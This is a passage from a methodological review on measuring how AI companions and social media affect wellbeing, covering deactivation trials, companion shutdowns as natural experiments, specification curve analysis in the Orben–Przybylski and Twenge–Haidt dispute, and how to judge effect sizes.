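That is implausibly large. But if they were only about 0.2 SD less lonely, including them would make the result statistically insignificant. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted their end-of-trial results to account for uneven dropout and got estimates of a similar size.

Oddly, the loneliness difference was larger two weeks after the trial, when both groups were free to use AI again, than during it. People may have kept up the contacts they had made. The increase could also be due to chance, because the two confidence intervals overlap considerably (about 0.01 to 0.19 SD less lonely during the trial and 0.03 to 0.30 afterwards).

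### Payment, attachment and expectations

Deactivation trials include only people willing to stop for the money on offer. In the 2018 Facebook trial, 39% of recruits wanted $102 or more, so the randomised comparison excluded them. In the 2020 trial, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, mostly because few people click on such invitations.

Refusal to take part is likely to be a bigger problem with companions. Someone who regards a chatbot as a partner may refuse to leave it for $40 a week, or for any sum. A trial would then miss the most attached users, who may have the most to gain or lose. Researchers could ask everyone to name a price, as Allcott and colleagues did in 2018, and then check whether the effect of stopping differs between people who named low and high prices. If it does, they shouldn't assume that the average effect applies to people who refused.

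The payments can also affect the results directly. Participants in the AI trial earned $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. At the follow-up, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD on each measure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take time to develop, but people might feel the same after completing any difficult two-week challenge for money. A control group that gave up something else for two weeks, such as online video, would help separate the effect of giving up AI from the effect of completing a paid challenge.

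Participants also know whether they have stopped, and most will have heard that phones and chatbots are bad for them, so their expectations could influence their answers. According to the World Happiness Report, Meta ran a trial in 2020 in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative". Expectations could have affected the results, but that objection applies to almost any such trial and doesn't show how large the effect was. Allcott and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in the 2018 trial and found none.

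Companion users may have the opposite motive. If they fear that researchers want to restrict the product, they may exaggerate how much they miss it. Researchers could ask them beforehand what they hope the study will find.

A deactivation trial of companion users would need more precautions than the ChatGPT trial. Some people talk to a companion because they are suicidal or have nobody else, and it would be wrong to pay them to lose it without other support. Researchers could screen for these risks, let participants return to the companion at any time, and keep surveying those who do. They would also have to block other chatbots, or some participants would recreate their companion elsewhere.

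### Facebook's arrival on campus

Sometimes an outside event changes who can use a product, which can provide a comparison without anyone having to volunteer. A strong example is a 2022 study of Facebook by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook opened to US colleges in stages from 2004, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to a summary by Allcott and colleagues.

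This design is convincing for three reasons. Students did not decide when their college got Facebook, so a student's break-up could not have caused its arrival. Comparing them with students at colleges that didn't have Facebook yet accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a general rise in student stress. The surveys covered students in general, including those who never joined Facebook, so the results don't depend on who chose to post online.

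Everyone's social life can change at once when Facebook arrives at a college, so the study also captures effects on whole groups that trials of scattered individuals miss. The World Happiness Report describes research in which college students wanted payment to quit social media alone but would pay to have most other students quit with them.

The design still has weaknesses. Facebook didn't choose the order of colleges at random, so the result depends on assuming parallel trends. Facebook also had no news feed then and less than 1% of today's users. And the study measures the effect of introducing a product, while removing one may not have the opposite effect.

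### When companies change or remove companions

Companion companies have also caused many abrupt changes. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes four well-known cases. Each could serve as a natural experiment, but some are much better suited to it than others.

| Event | What changed | Who was exposed | Possible comparison group | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
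| Replika, early 2023 | The company removed erotic role-play but kept the companions | Users with romantic or sexual relationships with their companion | Replika users who had never used the feature | The shock of a changed companion |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 | Users attached to GPT-4o | People who used ChatGPT only for work; users of other assistants | The loss of one model, with a replacement available |
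| Character.AI, November 2025 | The company barred under-18s from open-ended chat | Users under 18 | Users who had just turned 18 | First the shock, then perhaps the effect of losing access |
| Soulmate, a companion app | The whole service shut down | All its users | Users of similar apps that stayed open | Grief, then perhaps the effect of having no companion |

The Replika and GPT-4o cases show little about the effect of using a companion, because users lost a particular personality or kind of relationship but could still use a companion. Research on Replika described users who felt their companion had become someone else, mourned it, and reported worse mental health. This is evidence that sudden changes can harm users, which companies should take seriously. It doesn't show whether users had been better or worse off with the companion than they would have been without one.

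Soulmate's users lost the whole product. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around the time of the shutdown. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, but many also tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A researcher who assumed that their use had stopped would wrongly count people who had switched apps as having no companion.

Character.AI's restriction is the most promising of the four. It followed legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and it applied to minors regardless of their wellbeing. A 17-year-old lost access while an otherwise similar 18-year-old kept it. If researchers had surveyed both age groups before the October 2025 announcement, they could compare how each group's loneliness changed over the following year. They could also follow the 17-year-olds as they turned 18 and became eligible again.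 Turning 18 changes other things too, so researchers would need to compare them with people of the same age who had never used the service.

This would work only if the restriction changed actual use. Some teenagers may have given a false age or moved to another chatbot, and they may include the most attached users. The researchers should first check how far total companion use fell among the younger group. Some users found losing their companion very distressing, so differences in the first few weeks would probably reflect mainly that loss. A difference that remained a year later would be better evidence about the effect of use.

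### Thirty disruptions on Reddit

Do and colleagues also looked for a pattern across 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, measuring signs of distress in posts on the platforms' Reddit forums. Their statistical model uses data from before each disruption and posts from unrelated forums to predict how much distress there would have been without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the predicted and measured distress.

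Posts showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression right after disruptions began. The increases were generally larger when the change removed or severely restricted the relationship. Distress also tended to be worse when companies did little to help users with the transition, for example by letting them export their data.

Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose the events. Unless users had lost access completely, an event counted only if there was a documented negative reaction to it. This rule sensibly excludes trivial updates, but it also selects events partly by the outcome being studied. Suppose updates have no effect on average, and distress on a forum varies randomly from week to week along a bell curve. The fifth of updates with the most distress would still average about 1.4 SD above normal. The results therefore describe disruptions that upset people,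 not the typical change to a companion.

The posts also can't show how many people were upset. Suppose 10 of 100 daily posts on a forum express distress. If the people who write those 10 start posting three times as often after an update, and everyone else posts as before, the share rises to 30 of 120, or 25%, even though no additional person has become distressed. Following the same individuals before and after the update would help distinguish more frequent posting from more people being upset.

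Even if every estimate were exact, the study would measure the immediate shock of losing the companion. That is the right outcome to measure for a company deciding how to close a service, or for a regulator weighing the harm of a sudden ban. The effect of having used the companion would appear only later, if at all, once users' grief had faded and they had found other ways to spend their time.

The next time a company retires a companion, it could produce much stronger evidence by randomly dividing users into groups that lose access several months apart, much as colleges gained Facebook at different times. Users who still had access would be the comparison group. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, so each group should get the same notice before its own date. The dates would have to be far enough apart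 for the first group's grief to subside before the last group loses access, because after that no comparison group remains.

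## Testing whether the result depends on analysis choices

Reasonable choices about how to analyse the same data can lead to different conclusions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the preprint reporting the survey of Character.AI users, relates wellbeing to people's willingness to confide in chatbots. Among people not classed as companionship users, each extra unit of willingness went with wellbeing 0.08 points higher (p = 0.049) when the researchers classed people by their stated main purpose, and 0.10 points higher (p = 0.063) when they used people's own descriptions instead. Only the smaller association passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a team that ran just one of these analyses could have reported an association or reported finding none, depending on which it chose.

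### How choices multiply

A *specification* is one complete set of analysis choices. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 adults about their chatbots and their wellbeing, and consider these options:

| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Loneliness; social connection; general wellbeing; depression and anxiety | 4 |
| Dose | Minutes with any chatbot; minutes of companionship conversation; willingness to confide | 3 |
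| Control variables | Age and gender; those plus earlier loneliness and recent break-ups; all of those plus time with friends | 3 |
| Sample | Everyone; only people who passed an attention check | 2 |
| Statistical model | Ordinary regression; a version that gives extreme scores less weight | 2 |

Any option can go with any other, so the number of specifications is

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144

If chatbot use had no relation to wellbeing, about 7 of the 144 analyses would still have a p-value below 0.05 on average. Researchers can end up reporting one of these without being dishonest, because they may try a few analyses, find one that makes sense, and come to believe it was the obvious choice from the start. Readers then see a single estimate and can't tell how the other 143 would have turned out.

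Flexible analysis choices can also hide a real effect. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan et al., 2019) makes this point about researchers who repeat someone else's study and report that they did not find the effect.

Registering one specification in advance prevents this kind of selection. But it doesn't show whether the other reasonable specifications would agree with it.

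### Building a specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed running all the reasonable specifications and showing every result. The method works like this:

1. List the specifications that are justified in theory and statistically valid.
2. Run each one and record its estimate and p-value.
3. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them. Below each one, mark the choices that produced it.
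4. Create data in which use and wellbeing are unrelated, and run the same specifications on it. Repeat this hundreds of times.
5. Check how often the no-effect data produce a curve as extreme as the real one.

The marks under the plot show which analysis choices affect the result. For example, if every estimate at the harmful end uses minutes of companionship conversation as the dose, the result depends on the choice of dose measure.

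How researchers create the no-effect data depends on the study's design. In a randomised trial, they can shuffle the group labels so that the labels are unrelated to the groups people were actually in. Shuffling doesn't work for a survey, because it would also remove the links between companion use and the control variables, such as age or recent break-ups.

For surveys, researchers instead subtract the estimated association from the outcome. Suppose a specification estimates that each daily minute with a companion goes with 0.2 points more loneliness. Nadia scores 50 and uses her companion for 30 minutes, so her new score is

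50 − (0.2 × 30) = 44

Once the researchers have done this for everyone, minutes and loneliness are unrelated in that specification, but the relationships between minutes and everything else are unchanged. They then draw 1,000 people at random from the altered data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and rerun the analysis. This redrawing is called *bootstrapping*.

Researchers can compare the real curve with the no-effect curves on the median estimate, the number of estimates that point in the majority direction, and the number of those that are statistically significant. The specifications use the same people and often the same questions, so one unusual sample can make dozens of estimates significant together. Suppose 30 of the 144 real estimates are significant and point the same way, when chance would produce about 7 on average. If 40 of 500 no-effect curves contain at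 least 30 such estimates, the p-value is 40 ÷ 500 = 0.08, and chance remains a plausible explanation.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take those storms less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Most estimates linked feminine names to more deaths, but few were statistically significant, and the curve as a whole did not differ significantly from curves in which names had no effect.

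### Orben and Przybylski's three curves

Orben and Przybylski brought the method into the screen-time dispute in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. They studied how wellbeing was related to technology use in three large surveys that other researchers had already analysed with conflicting results. Registering an analysis plan would have convinced few people, because the data were freely available and nobody could prove they hadn't looked at them first. *Improving Transparency*, the version of the study in Orben's thesis, gives the details.

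| Survey | Adolescents | Specifications run | Median coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey, US | 74,814 | 372 | −0.035 |
| Monitoring the Future, US | 268,672 | 40,966 | −0.005 |
| Millennium Cohort Study, UK | 11,872 | 20,004 | −0.032 |

*A coefficient of −0.035 means that one SD more technology use went with wellbeing 0.035 SD lower.*

The three surveys covered 355,358 adolescents in total. The British one alone allowed 603,979,752 specifications. It asked adolescents 24 questions about their wellbeing and their caregivers another 25, and Orben and Przybylski treated every possible combination of questions from either set as a measure of wellbeing. With six measures of technology use, and either a fixed set of controls or none, this gives

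(2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752

They ran only 20,004 of these to save computing time. Counting every combination of questions was reasonable because earlier researchers had combined questions from these surveys in many inconsistent ways.

The associations were small but not due to chance. For each survey, none of the 500 no-effect curves had a median as large as the real one, so the p-value is below about 1 in 500. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a figure from the British data. Squaring the British median coefficient of −0.032 gives only 0.1%, because positive and negative coefficients offset each other in that median. The 0.4% is instead the median share of variation explained across specifications, and those shares are always positive. Even if the estimate is sound, that doesn't settle whether 0.4% is too small to matter.

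The overall medians also conceal large differences between specifications:

| Survey | Choice | Median coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey | Electronic devices | −0.071 |
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey | Television | −0.012 |
| Monitoring the Future | Social media | −0.031 |
| Monitoring the Future | Weekend television | +0.008 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | Social media | −0.056 |
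| Millennium Cohort Study | Electronic games | +0.013 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | Adolescents rate their own wellbeing | −0.046 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | Caregivers rate it | About 0 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | No control variables | −0.068 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | With control variables | −0.005 |

The gap between adolescents' and caregivers' ratings suggests that part of the association comes from having one person answer both sets of questions, since mood can affect both sets of answers. But caregivers may miss unhappiness that their children hide.

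The control variables seem to remove nearly all of the British association. But the analyses that included them covered far fewer adolescents (a median of 6,566, compared with 11,018 without controls), because Orben and Przybylski dropped anyone with a missing answer. Some of the reduction could therefore come from who was left in the sample.

The curves also show how earlier findings compare with the results of other analysis choices. In 2017, Twenge and colleagues used Monitoring the Future to link social media with lower wellbeing. When Orben and Przybylski located that team's choices on their curve for social media, without control variables, the estimate fell at the 12th percentile, meaning that only about one specification in eight gave a more negative result.

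The study became famous for comparing technology use with other things measured in the same surveys. In one of the US surveys, eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with wellbeing as technology use was. In the British survey, wearing glasses was more negatively associated with wellbeing than technology use was. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were probably too small to warrant a change in policy.

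### The replies from Twenge, Haidt and colleagues

*Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), a reply by Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues, argued that Orben and Przybylski had made six individually defensible analytical choices that together hid a larger association. The comparison with potatoes, for instance, averaged all digital media, including television. Orben and Przybylski had also analysed boys and girls together, although many studies had found stronger associations among girls. Haidt summarises the reply in After Babel's *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023).

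Another objection was that some of the control variables could be mediators. The British set included how close adolescents felt to their parents and their negative attitudes towards school, both of which heavy social media use might affect. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, a running review that Haidt, Rausch and Twenge maintain, Haidt makes the same point about a British government report. The report found only a weak association between social media use and girls' psychological health after controlling for online bullying, sleep and seeing friends, which are some of the main ways social media might do harm.

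In 2022, Twenge, Haidt and two other colleagues reran the specification curves on the same three surveys, in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use is Linked to Poor Mental Health*. They reproduced the original results when they used the original settings. Then they made four changes:

- They analysed activities such as social media separately instead of combining them with television.
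- They analysed girls and boys separately.
- They removed possible mediators from the controls.
- They gave each wellbeing scale equal weight, so that a scale with many subscales could not dominate the curve.

Among girls, the median association between social media use and mental health now ranged from −0.11 to −0.24. It was stronger than those for binge drinking, obesity or hard drug use in the same data.

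Both sets of results can be correct because they measure different things. Orben and Przybylski estimated a typical association for all adolescents and all screens. A parent wondering about a daughter's Instagram account needs something closer to the 2022 estimate. Orben and Przybylski's own figures support part of the criticism. When they looked only at social media, the median association was nearly twice as large in the British survey and about six times as large in Monitoring the Future.

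Orben and Przybylski were right that a single estimate from such flexible data is weak evidence. Their opponents, Haidt and colleagues, agree that analytical freedom is a problem, and one of the group's assistants built a website where anyone can try different specifications on the British data. The 2022 team also chose its four changes after seeing the 2019 results. Haidt and Twenge had argued in books that social media was harmful, and they write in their review that they are "not unbiased". Still, the team had reasons for the changes that didn't depend on the result, such as earlier studies that had found stronger associations among girls.

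Later research gives some support for analyzing girls and boys separately, but the difference between them depends on the outcome. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, which followed participants over time, found that social networking site use was more strongly associated with depressive symptoms in girls than in boys, but found no sex difference for anxiety.

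The two sides' estimates for social media are now fairly close. After Babel notes that a 2020 review by Orben put the association with wellbeing between −0.10 and −0.15 for boys and girls together. But the argument about combining technologies has continued. When accused of having "blended" different technologies in later work, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that their papers had specifically described Facebook adoption.

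### How near-duplicates move the median

A specification curve gives each specification one vote, so the median depends on how many versions of each analysis the researchers include. Suppose a companion study has five specifications. Three use a loneliness scale and two use a sleep scale, both scored so that negative numbers mean companion users are worse off:

−0.20, −0.18, −0.16, −0.02, 0.00

The median is −0.16. The researchers then add four more versions of the sleep scale, each leaving out a different question. These give −0.02, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.00, so the full list is now

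−0.20, −0.18, −0.16, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0.00, 0.00

The median has shrunk from −0.16 to −0.02, although the researchers have learned almost nothing new. Reporting a separate median for each outcome avoids the problem. The median for loneliness is −0.18 in both lists, and the median for sleep is −0.01 in both.

The same thing could have happened in Orben and Przybylski's British curve. Its 20,004 specifications used 1,667 measures of wellbeing, of which 1,607 were random combinations of questions. Almost exactly half of these measures came from caregivers, whose answers showed a median association of about zero. Drawing three times as many combinations from the caregivers' questions would have moved the overall median closer to zero, while leaving caregivers out would have made it −0.046.

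Some specifications in the first US survey are exact copies of others. Orben and Przybylski combined answers to five yes-or-no questions either by averaging them or by recording whether someone had answered yes to any of them. When a specification uses only one question, both methods give the same result. The total of 372 counts these cases twice, so 30 of the specifications add no information. This probably made little difference to the median, but duplicates can easily get into a curve when software generates the list of specifications.

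### One question per curve

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) argues that specifications belong on the same curve only if they are equally good ways of answering the same question. (*Multiverse analysis* is a broader name for methods that run many specifications.) If one option is clearly better, researchers should use it and drop the others. If they can't tell which is better and the choice could matter, they should run a separate curve for each option and treat the results as exploratory.

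A few unsound options can leave most specifications with at least one flaw. Suppose researchers face five decisions, each with one sound option and one unsound one. Only one of the 2⁵ = 32 possible specifications uses only sound options, so the median result mostly reflects the other 31.

Some options can be worse than others because their measures contain more error. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise Orben and Przybylski for including such options. The caregivers' questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.80 when researchers use all 25 questions, but about 0.39 when they use four and 0.14 when they use one. Unreliable measures weaken associations, so including them pulls the median towards zero.

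The criticism is fair, but Del Giudice and Gangestad seem to overstate how many short measures the study used. Their figure of more than 15,000 matches the 15,275 possible combinations of one to four questions out of 25, but Orben and Przybylski used only 834 caregiver measures of any length. If every possible combination was equally likely to be drawn, most of their random combinations contained between 10 and 15 questions, and a 12-question measure would have a reliability of about 0.66.

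Adding a control variable can change the question an analysis answers. An early draft by Simonsohn and colleagues, quoted by Del Giudice and Gangestad, warned that analyses with and without certain controls are "different answers to different questions". For example, a companion may affect wellbeing partly by changing how much time users spend with friends. An analysis that controls for this mediator no longer estimates the companion's total effect.

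Del Giudice and Gangestad used a simulation to show how much a bad control can distort results. They created data on 300 imaginary people in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression, and measured inflammation with four imperfect biological markers. They ran every combination of 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of controls and 4 rules for extreme values, or 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, some of those in the wrong direction. Most readers would have concluded that inflammation had no effect on depression.

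They then kept only the six specifications they could justify. All six estimates were significant, with a median of 0.15. The estimates fell short of 0.20 largely because the markers were imperfect.

Much of the difference arose because many of the 1,216 specifications controlled for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression made people tired. A variable that two others influence is called a *collider*, and controlling for it distorts the relation between them. If two people are equally tired and one has little inflammation, that person's tiredness probably has another cause, such as depression. Comparing equally tired people therefore makes inflammation look less harmful than it is. When Del Giudice and Gangestad added fatigue to their six specifications, the median fell to −0.02. They couldn't have determined from the simulated data alone whether to include it, because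 a model in which fatigue causes depression would have fitted equally well.

Controlling for scores on a questionnaire about problematic chatbot use could have the same effect in companion research. Heavy use probably raises these scores, and feeling miserable may too. Among people with the same score, the heavier users may then be less miserable than the lighter ones, which would make heavy use look better for people than it is.

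### Confounders shared by every specification

A specification curve shows whether a result depends on the choices listed. It can't correct an error that all the specifications have in common. Suppose companions have no effect on loneliness, but people who have just lost a job are both lonelier and more likely to use one, and the survey didn't ask about jobs. Without this confounder, the estimates would have run from 0.03 SD less loneliness to 0.03 SD more. If it adds 0.08 SD to each of them, the whole curve moves:

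| | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confounder | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| With the confounder | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.11 |

Every specification now links companion use to more loneliness. In a large sample, the comparison with no-effect data would also correctly show that chance is an unlikely explanation, because the association is real. But the companion did not cause the added loneliness, and a thousand more specifications would not reveal that if they also left out job loss.

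In Orben and Przybylski's analysis of Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a median association with wellbeing of −0.182, about 33 times as negative as technology use. Unhappy teenagers may listen to more music, and few people would conclude that music harms them that much. The same explanation could apply to social media, and neither the 2019 curves nor the 2022 ones can rule it out.

A randomised comparison avoids this problem. In such a comparison, a specification curve can test whether the estimated effect depends on choices such as how researchers handle missing answers or extreme scores.

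### Specification curves for companions

Researchers already compare some alternative measures of companion use. In their 12-month study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues ran separate models for intensity of use, companionship and self-disclosure. These measures aren't interchangeable. Companionship, judged from people's own descriptions, predicted companionship a year later with a coefficient of 0.28, compared with 0.42 for intensity. Either people's reasons for using chatbots change more than their intensity of use, or the companionship measure has more error.

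A full curve would cover more choices, but researchers would first have to decide which ones belong together. Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a recent guide to multiverse analysis, also include checks of whether specifications are defensible and equivalent. For companions, the choices might divide like this:

| Choice | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-item or three-item loneliness scale | Same curve | Both measure loneliness, with similar reliability |
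| Different reasonable rules for removing careless answers | Same curve | The question stays the same if few people are removed |
| Ordinary regression or one that gives extreme scores less weight | Same curve | Usually no strong reason to prefer either |
| General chatbot use or companionship use | Separate curves | They are different activities |
| Loneliness or depression | Separate curves | A companion could improve one and worsen the other |
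| Outcome straight after a chat or weeks later | Separate curves | Brief relief differs from lasting change |
| With or without current time with friends as a control | Separate curves | It may be a confounder or a mediator |
| Usage logs or remembered minutes | Logs only, if they are complete | Memory adds error that may depend on mood |
| Leaving out an important confounder that the survey measured | Exclude | The estimate is needlessly biased |
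| Comparing users and non-users on dependence on a chatbot | Exclude | Non-users have no chatbot to depend on |
| Adjusting a trial's results for minutes of use | Exclude | Assignment may have changed the minutes |

By the rule in the last row, the two versions of the MIT and OpenAI trial cannot go on the same curve, because only the earlier one adjusted for minutes of use.

Some of these judgments need a calculation. If the internal consistency of the two loneliness scales (0.84 and 0.72) reflects their reliability, a correlation of 0.20 between companion use and true loneliness would appear as about 0.18 on the longer scale and 0.17 on the shorter one. That difference is small enough to put both scales on the same curve.

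General use and companionship use need separate curves because the first Character.AI survey linked them to wellbeing in opposite directions. The median of a pooled curve might be near zero, which would describe neither finding. Different kinds of users may need separate curves too. Sahandi and Banks grouped people by their relationship with AI before comparing their loneliness, because earlier research suggested that effects vary with age, attachment style and patterns of use.

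Applying these rules to the 144 specifications removes most of them. The four outcomes and three dose measures give 12 different questions, so the researchers need 12 curves. A third of the specifications control only for age and gender, although the survey also asked about earlier loneliness and break-ups, so the researchers should drop those 48. Another 48 control for time with friends, which may have changed because of the companion, so they belong in a separate exploratory analysis. Each of the 12 main curves then has four specifications, from two samples and two statistical models:

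12 × 2 × 2 = 48

Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that researchers shouldn't consider an analysis more credible just because it has more specifications. A curve with four points can be informative, even if another has 20,004. Similar estimates at all four points show that the researchers' remaining choices barely matter, and if the estimates differ widely, four are few enough to examine individually.

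Dividing the analysis into 12 curves means a researcher could publish only the most striking one. The researchers should therefore name their main question before seeing the data and publish all 12 curves. They should also list the specifications they excluded and explain why, since critics may reasonably disagree with those choices. In the screen-time dispute, Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues could test their objections because they had the survey data. Researchers studying AI companions can let critics do the same by publishing their code and, where participants' privacy allows, their data.

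## Judging how large an effect matters, including unequal and rare harms

Suppose a large trial finds that an AI companion makes people 0.13 SD lonelier, and every reasonable analysis gives about the same answer. Readers may still disagree about whether that is trivial or alarming. Screen-time researchers have argued over numbers of this size since 2019, partly because they describe the same association in different units.

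### The potato comparison and the reply

Orben and Przybylski found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, and compared it with eating potatoes and wearing glasses. According to the University of Oxford's press release *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019), the negative association with wellbeing was 2.7 times as large for smoking marijuana as for screen use, and 4.3 times as large for being bullied.

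Few people think potatoes make teenagers unhappy, so the potato comparison, like the association with listening to music, is better evidence about confounding than about how much screen use matters. But if the associations were causal, the figures would be less reassuring, because screen use would be nearly a quarter as harmful as being bullied, and far more teenagers use screens than are bullied.

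The main reply was that "variance explained" makes important effects look small. Twenge, in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small?*, points out that childhood lead exposure has a correlation of only −0.11 with adult IQ. *Six facts about screens and teen mental health*, from the Institute for Family Studies, cites a US survey of high school students in which 12% of those who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had attempted suicide, compared with 6% of those who used them for one hour. The correlation between device use and suicide attempts in that survey was just 0.06.

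### Translating between measures

The correlation is the square root of the share of variance explained, so 0.4% corresponds to

*r* = √0.004 ≈ 0.06

If people fall into two equal groups, such as users and non-users, the difference between the groups in standard deviations is

*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.13

This assumes that scores vary about equally within each group. If only one person in five is a user, the same correlation corresponds to about 0.16 SD.

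A difference in averages also changes how many people have severe problems. Suppose 10% of people score above a questionnaire's cut-off for depression. If the scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.28 SD above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.10 SD, the cut-off is 1.18 SD above the new average, and 11.9% of people exceed it.

| Difference | Correlation (equal groups) | Variance explained | Share above a cut-off that was 10% | Share above a cut-off that was 1% |
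|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 0.02 | 0.06% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.10 SD | 0.05 | 0.25% | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.13 SD | 0.06 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.20 SD | 0.10 | 1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.50 SD | 0.24 | 6% | 21.7% | 3.4% |

The last two columns assume that scores follow a bell curve and that a companion shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Neither assumption is quite true of depression, since many people report almost no symptoms and a companion probably affects people differently. Researchers who have the individual scores should directly count the people above the cut-off.

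In the 0.13 SD row, a randomly chosen user would be worse off than a randomly chosen non-user about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But the share of people above the 10% cut-off would be a quarter higher among users. Both descriptions are correct, so researchers should report both.

Correlations are especially misleading for uncommon outcomes, because even a doubling of suicide attempts can look negligible as a share of variance. If half the students in the US survey had been heavy device users and the rest light users, a doubling from 6% to 12% would have produced a correlation of 0.10 and explained about 1% of the variance. If one in ten had been heavy users, the correlation would have been 0.07. However, the doubling compares the two ends of the scale, and students who are already in distress may spend more time on their devices.

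### Scaling an association up to a population

Any real harm adds up as more people experience it, but so do the product's benefits and the downsides of restricting it, so multiplying only the harm by the number of users doesn't help anyone decide what to do. This limits the common argument that small effects matter because so many people experience them. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes an example from HLI, a group that studies wellbeing. Many scholars would call an effect of 0.09 SD trivial, but HLI argues that it could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people.

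The argument also holds only if the association is causal and stays the same size outside the study. Haidt and Rausch's chapter in the World Happiness Report cites a pooled estimate that the odds of depression rise by 13% with each daily hour of social media. They extrapolate that the average US adolescent, who spends about five hours a day on it, has a risk of depression over 50% higher than someone with little or no use. The arithmetic is correct, since five steps of 13% multiply the odds by 1.13⁵ ≈ 1.84, which would raise a 15% risk to about 25%.

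But the calculation counts the whole association as harm and assumes that every hour adds the same proportion. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues argued in their commentary on the time-use diaries that the relation is curved and that light users have higher wellbeing than non-users. If so, the first hour shouldn't count as adding to the risk of depression.

Extrapolating from trials avoids some of these problems. An AI-written critique on Replication Index objects to Haidt's claim, based on a two-week trial with college students, that cutting back on social media could reduce clinical depression by about a third. A shift of 0.22 SD would indeed lower the share of people above a cut-off from 10% to 6.7%, but it is doubtful whether the benefit would last and apply to adolescents.

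Anvari, Kievit, Przybylski, Orben and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, ask anyone who claims that a small effect will add up to a large one to name the mechanisms that could make it grow and those that could make it shrink, and to explain why one set should outweigh the other. An effect may grow through repetition or by spreading to other people. It may shrink if people get used to the cause, act against it, or return to their usual mood. Anyone who dismisses an effect as too small has to make the same case. Primbs et al. (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, likewise ask for evidence and falsifiable reasoning.

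Trials that randomly assign individuals can also understate the effect on a population. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, lists several ways social media could affect people who don't use it. Users may show them content, low mood may spread between friends, non-users may miss out on social life, and institutions may reorganise around the product. Felton recommends trials that randomly assign whole groups, and suggests them for generative AI too. For companions, researchers could randomly choose which schools or student residences get access, then survey everyone there, including people who never open the app.

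### Deciding in advance what would matter

Before the results are in, researchers can set a *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest effect that would change the decision the study is meant to inform. This avoids later arguments about whether an effect is large enough to matter. A regulator might decide that one extra case of depression per 100 users would justify action. If 10% of people are above the cut-off now, a rise to 11% corresponds to a shift of about 0.055 SD, under the assumptions above. Researchers can also ask people how much their score has to change before they notice a difference in their lives.

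Many studies take their threshold for a meaningful effect from earlier research. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), a diary study of Dutch adolescents, used a threshold of 0.05 because methodologists recommend it for this kind of model and a review had found effects of that size. That kept the researchers from moving the threshold later, but it doesn't show that an effect of 0.05 matters to anyone.

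An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out effects as large as the limit. With a limit of 0.10 SD, researchers run one test against a harm of at least 0.10 SD and another against a benefit of at least that size. If both are significant at the 5% level, any average effect is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided.

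Some results from earlier sections show the possible outcomes:

| Comparison | Effect in SD | 90% interval | With a limit of 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm against cold chatbot, emotional health (Kirk and colleagues) | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.04 | No meaningful average effect |
| Advice on a problem against a hobby chat, later wellbeing (Luettgau and colleagues) | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.03 | No meaningful average effect |
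| Two weeks against one day without AI, loneliness | −0.10 | −0.18 to −0.02 | Some effect, perhaps too small to matter |
| The same trial, emotional state two weeks later | +0.08 | −0.05 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |

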